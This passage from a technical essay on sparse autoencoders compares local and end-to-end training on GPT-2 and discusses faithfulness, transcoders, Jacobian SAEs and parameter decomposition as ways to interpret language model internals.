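The researchers chose the training settings to get the best results from local SAEs, then reused them for the other two kinds. In the comments on *Identifying functionally important features with end to end*, the LessWrong post that presents the paper, they confirm that they put more effort into tuning the local SAEs. Any bias from tuning should therefore favour the local SAEs.

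The next table compares SAEs that do similar damage to the model's predictions.

| Layer | SAE | L0 | Live features | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end-plus-downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end-plus-downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
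| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end-plus-downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE uses 40 per cent as many active features per token as the local SAE for practically the same loss increase. The end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE uses 53 per cent as many and increases the loss less. Both have fewer live features than the local SAE.

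Matching the SAEs by L0 instead shows how much performance each kind preserves with a similar number of active features.

| Layer | SAE | L0 | Live features | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 18.4 | 18,000 | 0.101 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 18.6 | 20,000 | 0.043 |
| 2 | End-to-end-plus-downstream | 17.9 | 15,000 | 0.039 |
| 6 | Local | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
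| 6 | End-to-end-plus-downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 74.9 | 28,000 | 0.202 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end-plus-downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, Braun and colleagues found that for any given L0 between 50 and 300, the loss increase from both new kinds of SAE is less than 45 per cent of the local SAE's. The gap is smaller at layer 10. In the table, the end-to-end SAE's loss increase there is 65 per cent of the local SAE's and the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE's is 71 per cent, although both use somewhat fewer features.

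The saving in live features is less consistent than the saving in L0, so it is weaker evidence. With L0 matched, the end-to-end SAEs at layers 2 and 6 have more live features than the local ones. A higher learning rate leaves fewer live features in all three kinds of SAE with little drop in performance, so part of the difference between them may come from how strongly each loss drives the updates.

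An SAE trained on KL divergence can be expected to do well on cross-entropy loss, since both depend on the network's output. Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target, but they argue that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible and that it makes sense to optimise for this directly. The size of the gap between end-to-end and local training is still informative, because it would be small if local training had already found the features that matter.

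Local SAEs still did not catch up when given a dictionary of 76,800 features or twice as much training text, neither of which noticeably improved their curve. End-to-end training is slower because every step runs through all the later layers and back. At layer 2 it took 12 hours and 24 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 3 hours and 45 minutes for a local SAE. At layer 10, where few layers remain, it took 10 hours and 12 minutes, compared with 5 hours and 19 minutes. Overall, the new methods were 2 to 3.5 times slower, and the downstream term added only a few minutes.

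The main pattern also appeared halfway through the 8 layers of TinyStories-1M, although most runs on that model compared only local and end-to-end SAEs. Braun and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the curves were statistically significant across random seeds, because that would have taken too much compute. They did repeat a sample of runs with a second seed and got similar curves.

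At layer 2, the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE even did slightly better on KL divergence than the SAE trained on KL divergence and sparsity alone. Adding a term to the loss can't improve the best achievable trade-off between KL divergence and sparsity, so the plain end-to-end SAEs had probably not reached it. In the LessWrong discussion, the researchers suggest that the later-layer terms may help training and that better settings might remove the difference.

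### Interpretability and grammar

A dictionary that preserves the output would be less useful if its features were harder to understand. To test whether they were, Braun and colleagues scored about 200 randomly chosen features from each dictionary. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each feature from five texts that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict how strongly the feature would activate on 20 other examples, and the feature's score was the accuracy of those predictions.

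The average interpretability scores of local and end-to-end-plus-downstream SAEs with similar L0 did not differ significantly at any layer. When the SAEs were matched by loss increase instead, the end-to-end-plus-downstream features scored 0.08 higher at layer 2, 0.10 higher at layer 6, and about the same at layer 10. The local SAEs in that comparison have about twice as many active features per token, which may explain the difference. The scores are a rough measure, but they provide no evidence that the better performance came at the expense of interpretability.

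A test on grammar was inconclusive. The researchers ran GPT-2 on each SAE's reconstructions and used the faithfulness score described above to measure how much of its preference for the correct verb form remained. At layer 6, with SAEs matched for loss increase, the scores for sentences like "The athletes that the managers like do" were 79 per cent for the local SAE, 105 for the end-to-end SAE and 96 for the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE. A score above 100 means that the model became more confident in the correct verb. For sentences like "The secretary near the cars has", the scores were 96, 95 and 79 respectively. No kind of SAE was consistently ahead across all the layers and sentence types. The advantage on average web text did not reliably extend to grammar, though Braun and colleagues suspect that results on single tasks are noisy.

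### Later activations and random seeds

The layer-6 SAEs with similar loss increases produce similar outputs but affect the activations in between differently. The end-to-end SAE moves the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than the local SAE does. The end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE reconstructs layer 6 less accurately than the local SAE, but its errors in the later layers are nearly the same. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern at layers 2 and 10. The network may therefore compute its output differently when the end-to-end SAE is inserted, which would limit what that SAE's features reveal about the original network.

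Some of the error arises because the reconstructions are too short. At layer 6, excluding the first position in the text, they are on average 31 per cent as long as the original activations for the end-to-end SAE, 56 per cent for the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE and 92 per cent for the local SAE. GPT-2 rescales each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it, so a short vector in the right direction has almost the same immediate effect as a long one. An end-to-end SAE can therefore reduce its L1 penalty by shrinking all its feature activations. But later layers still add their updates at full size, so new content makes up too large a share of the residual stream. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the vectors before comparing them, the new SAEs' reconstructions matched the originals much better, but the overall pattern of differences between the three kinds stayed the same.

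The three kinds also differ in how reproducible their features are. Two local SAEs trained from different random seeds learn similar directions, as do two end-to-end-plus-downstream SAEs. Two end-to-end SAEs learn quite different directions, even though they perform about equally well.

The KL formula may partly explain why the features differ between seeds. If the output is insensitive to some direction, adding a little of that direction to a feature leaves the end-to-end loss almost unchanged, so the loss does not fully determine the feature's direction. This would be fairly harmless if features from different runs still responded to the same tokens. A reader of the LessWrong post tested this by measuring the overlap between the sets of tokens that activate matching features. The overlap between seeds was much lower for the end-to-end SAEs, so their features differ in what they detect as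 well as in direction.

Several different dictionaries can preserve the output equally well, so a feature can belong to one of them without being the unit that the network uses.

### Nearest neighbours and split features

Braun and colleagues also looked for signs of feature splitting. Because split features tend to point in similar directions, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. At layer 6, the average similarity was 0.04 higher for the local SAE than for the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE, and 0.166 higher than for the end-to-end SAE. The local features are more tightly clustered, which is consistent with more splitting. The larger number of live features does not explain the difference.

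The measure is only a proxy for splitting, because two features can point in similar directions and still have different meanings. Also, among SAEs of one kind, features had closer neighbours on average in dictionaries with fewer live features, though one might have expected the opposite.

Most end-to-end features have no close match in the local dictionary. The end-to-end-plus-downstream features fall into two groups, one with close local counterparts and one that points in very different directions. The LessWrong reader objected that such comparisons depend on which dictionary one starts from. If four local features surround one end-to-end feature, starting from the local dictionary gives four features with a match, while starting from the end-to-end dictionary gives only one. The reader then recomputed the similarities for part of the dictionaries, matching each feature at most once, and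 found the same overall pattern.

To see how the features differ, Braun and colleagues mapped the local and end-to-end-plus-downstream features from layer 6, with similar directions close together, and read through the features in several regions. One region has 20 end-to-end-plus-downstream features that respond to "by" or "from" in many contexts. The 31 local features there are more specific, with separate ones for "led by", "killed by" and "step-by-step". Another region has 67 local features and 3 end-to-end-plus-downstream features. All of them seem to raise the probability of words that open a new sentence, such as "However" or "Finally", but one is active in technical writing and another in recipes.

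In a third region, by contrast, the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE has 48 features, mostly for line breaks and the token that separates documents, while the local SAE has 2. Training on the output evidently removes some fine distinctions and adds others that local training leaves out.

### A direction the local SAE keeps

The direction of greatest variance before layer 10, which had very little effect on GPT-2's predictions, is the clearest example of content that only the local SAE preserves. It is almost exactly the direction of the activations at the first position of a text, which are far larger than those at other positions. Tokens that separate documents produce smaller outliers along it.

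At the first position, the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE reconstructs the component along this direction almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstruction. At later positions the correlation falls to 0.262, which is poor compared with the local SAE. This SAE also has only 2 features in the region where the local SAE has a cluster of 593. Some of the 593 make sense individually, but Braun and colleagues found no common theme apart from their geometry.

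Changing GPT-2's own activations along this direction, without any SAE, had almost no effect on the output. This suggests that the reconstruction is poor because there was nothing useful to learn, rather than because the SAE failed to learn something useful. The end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE therefore loses little by ignoring the exact value of this component. The penalty on later errors also had a much lower weight at layer 10 than at layer 6, so dropping the component probably added less to the training loss.

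The direction has the highest variance partly because activations are huge at the first position, where the experimenters did not intervene. Other directions may vary more at the remaining positions, so the intervention may have had a small effect partly because it changed the activations only slightly. Still, the variation that the local SAE tracks at those positions barely affects GPT-2's output.

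The 593 features may still affect the output, however. If one has a cosine of −0.5 with the direction, only a quarter of its squared length lies along that direction. The other three quarters lie in directions that may affect the output, and removing the feature would remove those parts too.

### Inefficient dictionaries and inert features

From the difference in loss increase, Braun and colleagues conclude that local SAEs learn features that are "not maximally important for explaining network performance". In their conference slides, they go a little further and warn that local SAEs "may learn less important or irrelevant features". The experiment supports the more cautious claim, which is about the efficiency of the whole dictionary. L0 and loss increase are totals and averages over many features, and a dictionary can be inefficient even if every feature in it affects the output.

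The example with two components shows why, if we now assume that both are positive and that the local SAE has a feature for each. When the output is $y=a_2$, the local feature for $a_1$ is inert, as before, and an end-to-end SAE omits it. When the output is $y=a_1+a_2$, an end-to-end SAE again needs only one feature, along the direction halfway between the two components. It reconstructs both components as $(a_1+a_2)/2$, which is usually wrong for each but gives exactly the right sum.

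| Output | Local features | End-to-end features needed | Inert local features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=a_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $y=a_1+a_2$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, end-to-end training halves the number of active features and preserves the output. Removing the local features one at a time is the only way to show that the first dictionary contains an inert feature and the second does not.

Splitting can have the same result. If a dictionary has separate features for "led by" and "killed by" when one feature for "by" would work nearly as well, it has more live features than it needs. Yet removing the "killed by" feature may well change the prediction after "killed by". The same applies to the local features that seem to predict sentence openers. A feature that makes "Afterwards" more likely in recipes affects the output, even if a broader feature could have most of the same effect.

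An SAE can also waste active features for reasons unrelated to what the output uses. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues kept local training but changed the encoder in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Their Gated SAE first determines which features are active and separately determines how strong they are, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first step. This largely eliminates shrinkage. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active features as standard SAEs for comparable fidelity, which the researchers measured by how well the model performs when the reconstructions replace its activations.

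That saving is about as large as the one from end-to-end training at layer 6, although the models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. Braun and colleagues used a standard L1 encoder for all three losses, which makes their comparison fair, but a better local design might well have narrowed the gap. So a local SAE using twice as many features as necessary is no reason to think that half of them are inert.

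A good score on the output is also weak evidence that any individual feature is right, because a dictionary can apparently preserve much of the output with directions that training has hardly shaped. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse on cross-entropy loss and KL divergence. When the decoder directions could move slightly, the SAEs matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes did better.

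In a follow-up to the grammar test, Braun and colleagues removed features individually from the layer-6 SAEs with similar L0. They set each feature to its average value, ranked the features by the effect on faithfulness, and then kept only the highest-ranked ones working normally. The end-to-end SAE reached high faithfulness with comparatively few features. The local and end-to-end-plus-downstream SAEs needed roughly the same number as each other, even though their loss increases differed greatly.

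## The same output by a different route

An end-to-end SAE can preserve a network's output while writing along directions that the network never uses. Suppose we add a third component to the earlier example, so that an activation consists of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the output is $y=a_2+a_3$. On real data $a_3$ is always 0, so the output depends only on $a_2$.

Suppose a dictionary has one feature, which reads $a_2$ and writes it along the third component. The activation $(a_1,a_2,0)$ becomes $(0,0,a_2)$, and the output is $0+a_2$, the same as before, so the KL divergence is zero on all real data. But anyone who used the feature's direction to find the relevant quantity in the network would look at the third component, which is always zero in real activations.

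The L1 penalty can even be lower for the foreign route than for the real one. If the output were $y=a_2+10a_3$, the feature could write $a_2/10$ along the third component and produce the same output with a tenth of the penalty. End-to-end training would then favour this feature over one along the second component.

Removing the feature does not reveal the problem. Subtracting its contribution from the original activation leaves $(a_1,a_2,-a_2)$, so the output $a_2+a_3$ falls to zero and the feature counts as causally relevant. A better test replaces $a_3$ with a naturally occurring value, such as its value from an unrelated text, as Braun and colleagues did for the direction before layer 10. Here the replacement changes nothing, because both values are 0.

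However, natural values are not a complete safeguard. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that replacing an activation's component along one direction with the component from another input can change the output through a dormant pathway, one that the network does not use on ordinary inputs.

The same toy network illustrates their warning. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ both equal some quantity $x$, with $a_3$ still 0 and the output still $a_2+a_3$. The activation varies with $x$ along the direction halfway between the first and third components. Swapping in the component along this direction from an input with the value $x'$ moves $a_1$ and $a_3$ by $(x'-x)/2$ each, so the output moves halfway to $x'$. The direction combines $a_1$, which carries $x$ but doesn't affect the output, with $a_3$, which affects the output but is 0 on every input. An experimenter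 might wrongly conclude from the swap that the network reads $x$ along this direction.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the network's internal mechanisms. Their definition measures explanatory faithfulness by how closely the explanation's activations match the network's at each layer. The dictionary that writes along $a_3$ is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

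Measuring faithfulness by closeness is awkward for inert content. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ are never negative and their squares average 9 and 1, respectively. The table gives the average squared error of four dictionaries at the SAE's own layer, at a later layer where $a_1$ is gone but $a_2$ and $a_3$ are still represented separately, and in the output.

| Dictionary | Own layer | Later layer without $a_1$ | Output |
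|---|---|---|---|
| Features for $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature for $a_2$ only | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature that reads $a_2$ and writes along $a_3$ | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature for $a_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we score a single feature by how closely it reconstructs the activations at the SAE's own layer, it does best by recording $a_1$, as in the two-component example, even though $a_1$ doesn't affect the output. If we score it by the output instead, recording $a_1$ no longer helps, but the correct feature ties with the foreign one, which produces the same output by a different route.

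This difficulty affects Ayonrinde and Jaburi's informal account less than their formal definition. Informally, an explanation is faithful if it matches the model's "ur-explanation", an idealised explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures. Such an explanation need not include $a_1$. The difficulty arises because the formal definition measures the match by the total distance between activations.

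Weighting each error by the output's sensitivity is equivalent to output matching here. The foreign dictionary makes an error of $-a_2$ in the second component and $+a_2$ in the third. The effects of these errors on the output cancel, so the KL approximation also gives zero. To detect the fault, a measure would have to penalise the two errors separately. That requires knowing in advance which components to keep separate, which is what the dictionary was meant to find out.

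### What the downstream term can and can't detect

The end-to-end-plus-downstream loss leaves out errors at the SAE's own layer but includes errors at later layers. Whether this avoids both faults depends on what the later layers keep. If they discard $a_1$ and keep $a_2$ and $a_3$ separate, the correct feature has no error there and the foreign one has an error of 2, so the loss favours the correct feature. If the next layer adds $a_2$ and $a_3$ and passes on only the sum, the foreign feature has no error either, so the loss doesn't detect it. If the next layer passes on all three components unchanged, the loss penalises the correct feature for dropping $a_1$.

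GPT-2 comes closest to passing everything on to later layers, because it has a residual stream. The downstream term should therefore exclude most routes that the original network doesn't use, while also making the SAE keep some content that doesn't affect the output. Increasing the term's weight $\beta_l$ forces the SAE to preserve whatever persists into later layers, and the loss becomes the plain end-to-end loss as $\beta_l$ approaches zero. For an SAE before layer 10, the term can compare only one later layer.

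Braun and colleagues' end-to-end-plus-downstream SAEs look like such a compromise. They kept later activations about as close to the originals as local SAEs did, and learned similar features from different seeds, yet they still dropped most of the variation along the inert direction before layer 10. These results make it unlikely that the SAEs reach the output by an entirely different route, but they don't show that any particular feature lies along a direction GPT-2 uses.

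Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, took feature directions from all three kinds of SAE at layer 6 and added them to GPT-2's activations in texts where those features were inactive. At a similar L0, the plain end-to-end features changed the output least. This surprised the researchers, who had expected training on the output to find the directions that affect it most. The end-to-end-plus-downstream features changed the output less than the local ones when the additions were small, but the gap narrowed as the additions grew.

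They suggest that end-to-end features are more isotropic, meaning they point more evenly in all directions, including ones that real activations seldom take. GPT-2's output is less sensitive to uniformly random directions than to directions along which activations typically vary. This difference also explains much of Gurnee's finding that SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. When Lee and Heimersheim used more realistic random directions, the gap nearly vanished at layer 6, although results varied between layers.

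If end-to-end features do point in directions the model makes little use of, that would fit the worry that end-to-end SAEs reproduce the model's output by a different route. But the test measures the effect of steering along these directions, not how much the model uses them. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 may also be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at any given L0.

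Lee and Heimersheim also extended the SAEs' errors by moving activations from the original towards the reconstruction and then past it. For both kinds of end-to-end SAE, the output changed little until the shift reached a length of about 50, and then changed sharply. Two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. If the reconstruction left out only content that doesn't affect the output, moving further in the same direction should still have had little effect.

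Shrinkage may be a less troubling explanation. The plain end-to-end reconstructions are so short that the shift points largely back towards zero. GPT-2's rescaling hides the shrinkage until the vector is close to zero, and beyond that point the vector's direction reverses.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, applies to SAEs because the same low KL divergence can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on how a dictionary achieved it. A local SAE isn't trained to lower KL divergence, so it can do so only by reproducing activations well. Its score is therefore some evidence that it has captured what the later layers use. An end-to-end SAE is trained to lower KL divergence, so it might have reached the same score by making the later layers compute the output differently than in the original network.

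Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible. That is a good reason to want a low KL divergence, but the objection is about how much a low value shows about a dictionary's features once the dictionary has been trained to lower it. They also use reconstruction error at later layers as a proxy for performance explained. This partly meets the objection, because reaching the same output by a different route would usually increase that error, but their training minimises that error too.

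Tests not used in training are more informative. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* found that SAEs trained end to end preserved predictions about as well as the alternatives but did notably worse on several of the SAEBench tests it used. One was RAVEL, which tests whether editing features can change one fact about something, such as a city's location, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. The paper takes this as a sign that end-to-end SAEs may learn fundamentally different features that achieve a similar KL divergence. The difference remained even though these SAEs were trained on squared error at their own layer as well as KL divergence.

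The low scores do not prove that the features are wrong. SAEBench mostly tests for features that are easy to separate and interpret, and a network's own representations may be more entangled. Training on the output also prevents shuffling activations from different texts, which could make learning less effective, but increasing the number of texts per training step from 2 to 32 made little difference during fine-tuning.

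### Selecting features by their gradients

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, use information about the output without making it the training target. They found that the effect of a change to an activation can vary by as much as a factor of a thousand depending on its direction. Their gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that takes account of this when it decides which features to keep. It ranks each feature by

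$$z_i\,\big(1+\beta\,|d_i^{\top}g|\big)$$

and keeps the $k$ features with the highest values. Here $z_i$ is the feature's strength before the selection, $d_i$ is its direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the network's cross-entropy loss with respect to the activation. The product $z_i\,|d_i^{\top}g|$ estimates how much the loss would change without the feature. Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000. The SAE's own training loss is still the reconstruction error.

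At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary TopK SAEs and did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. With 32 active features per token, 34 per cent of the dictionary was dead, compared with 43 per cent for TopK and 29 per cent for end-to-end SAEs. The largest difference was in steering, which Olmo and colleagues tested by adding each feature's direction to activations. On average, this raised the probability of the tokens that the direction points towards more than five times as much as it did for TopK features, mainly because fewer of these SAEs' features had no effect.

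The reconstruction loss discourages foreign routes to the same output. In the toy example, writing $a_2$ along $a_3$ would increase the error from 9 to 11. Olmo and colleagues also attribute to Lee and Heimersheim the hypothesis that end-to-end SAEs use space outside the typical range of activations. This goes further than the isotropy that Lee and Heimersheim propose. A gradient SAE has less opportunity to use that space.

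It could still learn a feature that affects the output but describes mostly inert content. A feature that points exactly along $a_1$ has a gradient product of zero, so it gets no boost in the ranking. But the loss still includes errors in $a_1$. Tilting the feature slightly towards $a_2$ would give it a large boost, because $\beta$ is so large, and it could still reconstruct mostly $a_1$.

### A short final stage on the output

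*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* keeps ordinary squared-error training for most of the run and adds KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. In that stage the loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the current ratio of squared error to KL divergence, recalculated at every step so that the two terms carry equal weight. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about 65,000 features.

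The final stage reduced the increase in cross-entropy loss by 20 to 50 per cent. With 40, 80 or 160 active features, it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same 500 million tokens in about half the time, but it did worse with 20.

Corrections that took much less compute achieved a large part of the gain. Adjusting the SAE's weights by a rank-2 matrix, a very restricted change, gave more than half of it. Adding a small trained layer after the SAE gave about 60 per cent, but adding one to an SAE that had already gone through the final stage brought almost no further improvement. A local SAE therefore seems to damage the output partly through a simple error that one can correct without learning a new dictionary. This makes a large increase in loss weaker evidence that an SAE has learned the wrong features, at least for these SAEs.

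The paper also compared fine-tuning on both terms with fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. The model's predictions were almost equally good, but the squared error was much worse without the reconstruction term. As in the foreign-route example, many different activations in this real model lead to nearly the same output, and KL divergence does not distinguish between them. Including the squared error keeps the SAE's reconstruction close to the original activation, and so close to the network's own route, but it also still penalizes the SAE for leaving out inert content.

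### Sparse links between features

The methods so far concern which features a dictionary contains. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, also try to simplify how one set of features produces the next. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on the input to an MLP and one on its output. The loss is

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

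where $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, and $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output feature $i$ changes with input feature $j$. The last term pushes each output feature to depend on only a few input features. Computing every rate would be hopeless, since two dictionaries of 32,000 features have about a billion pairs. But with 32 features active on each side, only 1,024 pairs matter for any token. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

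On Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large rates, with only a slight loss in reconstruction and in the model's performance. A rate describes only small changes, but it usually predicted the effects of larger ones too. When Farnik and colleagues reduced an input feature's strength by 1 (the median strength was 2.5), the rate almost exactly predicted the size of the effect for 97.7 per cent of pairs. The improvement over ordinary SAEs was much larger in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, which suggests that the method detects structure the model learned.

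These links are close to the network's own computation because they run through its real MLP and because the two squared-error terms discourage foreign directions. But no term in the loss involves the network's final output. If the MLP turned one inert feature into another, the method would describe that link accurately, even though the link would not affect what the network predicts.

### When the replacement computes differently

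A transcoder goes further than an SAE by replacing an MLP's computation. It predicts the MLP's output from its input through a sparse list of features. This can be a better way to find mechanisms. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this in a model whose MLP outputs are, by construction, sparse sums of known vectors. The average cosine similarity between the transcoder's directions and the true vectors was 53 per cent higher than for an SAE trained on the MLP's output.

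But a transcoder can learn to produce the right output by the wrong computation. Olah (2025) shows this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, using a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same ReLU terms. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training inputs copies of a point $p$, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now also learned a feature that responded to $p$ as a whole and produced $p$ as its output. With this feature, $p$ needs one active feature instead of three, but the original network contains nothing specific to $p$.

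In the original network, changing the second input does not affect the first output, but a feature with the output $p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p^{\top}x-b)$ makes the first output change with the second input at the rate $\lambda$. Olah therefore tried penalising the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, and in this example the memorised feature disappeared.

Olah calls the work preliminary and notes two limits. A transcoder can manipulate its Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active. An exact match may also be undesirable when the network is in superposition, because each neuron then helps represent several things and adds irrelevant entries to the Jacobian.

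A more recent paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), concludes that some of what transcoders learn is not relevant to the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and applied a trained linear map to their combined output. The resulting models had a lower KL divergence than models using transcoders but a much higher reconstruction error. Adding extra terms reduced the reconstruction error without improving the KL divergence.

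The linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the same kind of correction that helped local SAEs. The same study also found that, in the later layers, over half of all feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron. These features recurred across training runs and agreed relatively well with the MLP's Jacobian, while the remaining features varied more between runs and did not match the Jacobian.

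Replacing several layers at once can also reproduce their outputs while skipping a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute directly to the outputs of several later MLPs. Suppose a network's first layer computes $m=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and its second computes $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(m-1)$, and that on real data $x$ is either 0 or 2. When $x=2$, the network has $m=2$ and $z=1$. A single cross-layer feature with strength $x$ can write $x$ to the first layer's output and $x/2$ to the second's, which matches $m$ and $z$ on all the data. Representing both steps faithfully takes two active features, one for each step, so a sparsity penalty favours the single feature.

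Here even the intermediate activations match perfectly, so closeness at every layer does not guarantee a correct explanation either. The shortcut computes $z$ directly from $x$, while the network computes it from $m$. An experimenter can tell the two apart by setting $m$ to zero, which changes the network's $z$ to zero but leaves the shortcut's at 1. An unusual input would also distinguish them, because at $x=1$ the network gives $z=0$ and the shortcut gives 0.5.

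*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticises treating two mechanisms as equally faithful whenever their outputs match in every test, even if the readable parts of the replacement correspond to nothing in the original. It holds that a path traced through a replacement model is a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening. Setting $m$ to zero is such an intervention. The choice of intervention still matters, because removing the feature that wrote along $a_3$ changed the original network's output without showing that the network used that feature.

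### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition compresses the network's weights instead of its activations. It splits the weights into components and, for each input, looks for a small set of them that accounts for the output. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version of this method and tested it on three toy models. That version took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust method that needs less compute and was better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models.

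Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. Additional terms make up any remaining difference from $W$. The training objective favors pieces of which only a few are necessary on any one input, so that removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, barely changes the output.

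In the toy example, the output weights $(0,1,1)$ can be split into $(0,1,0)$, which reads $a_2$, and $(0,0,1)$, which reads $a_3$. The second piece is unnecessary because it always contributes zero on real data. No piece reads $a_1$, because its output weight is zero. Earlier weights that produce $a_1$ would have their own pieces, but these are also unnecessary because removing them never changes the output. The pieces act on the network's real activations, so none of them can get the right answer by moving $a_2$ to the third component, a route the network doesn't use.

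Requiring the pieces to sum to the real weights does not determine how to divide the parts of the weights that don't affect the output on real data. For example, $(0,1,5)$ and $(0,0,-4)$ also add up to the original weights, and because $a_3$ is always 0, $(0,1,5)$ works just as well on real data as $(0,1,0)$.

Testing every combination matters because the effects of removing unnecessary pieces can cancel out. Suppose 100 pieces each change the output by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing all 100 at once changes nothing, so they would seem harmless if that were the only test. Removing each with a probability of one half typically changes the output by about 0.5. Removing just the 50 that raise the output lowers it by 5. The 2025 method samples removals at random, whereas the 2026 method searches during training for the most damaging ones. An end-to-end SAE only has to preserve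 the output under a single replacement, which is a much weaker requirement.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that their decomposition trades off sparsity and reconstruction better than transcoders do, with less feature splitting and comparable interpretability. It was also more robust than end-to-end-trained alternatives when evaluated under conditions that differed from training. As a practical check, they edited the weights by hand to change the part of the model involved in emotion predictions, and the model changed as they had expected.

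They regard pieces with all these properties as strong candidates for the network's real mechanisms, but note that this assumes networks beyond toy models have such mechanisms. Their model is only about half the size of GPT-2 small, so the method has not yet been shown to work on much larger networks.

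## What happens when single features are tested

To find out whether a particular feature is inert, researchers have to change it individually and see what happens to the output, because comparing whole dictionaries can't show this. Bal did this in a toy network, and Liu and Deng did it for features whose effects they had predicted from a model's weights. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, asked whether features that predict a model's mistakes also influence its answers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that track the input from features that affect the output.

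| Study | Model and SAE | Features tested | Change made | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bal | Toy network; TopK SAEs with 128 features | Closest match to each known direction | Strength set to zero | Effect on the network's other outputs |
| Liu and Deng | Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B; public SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features | Features with a clear predicted effect | Strength set to zero where the feature peaks | Another feature active at the same position |
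| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B and 4B; public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features | Features that predict wrong answers | Strength set to zero, set to its average or raised | Randomly chosen active features |
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B and 9B; public SAEs with about 16,000 features | 100 random features per layer | Strength raised far above normal | Discarding features at random |

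### Good matches that are never active

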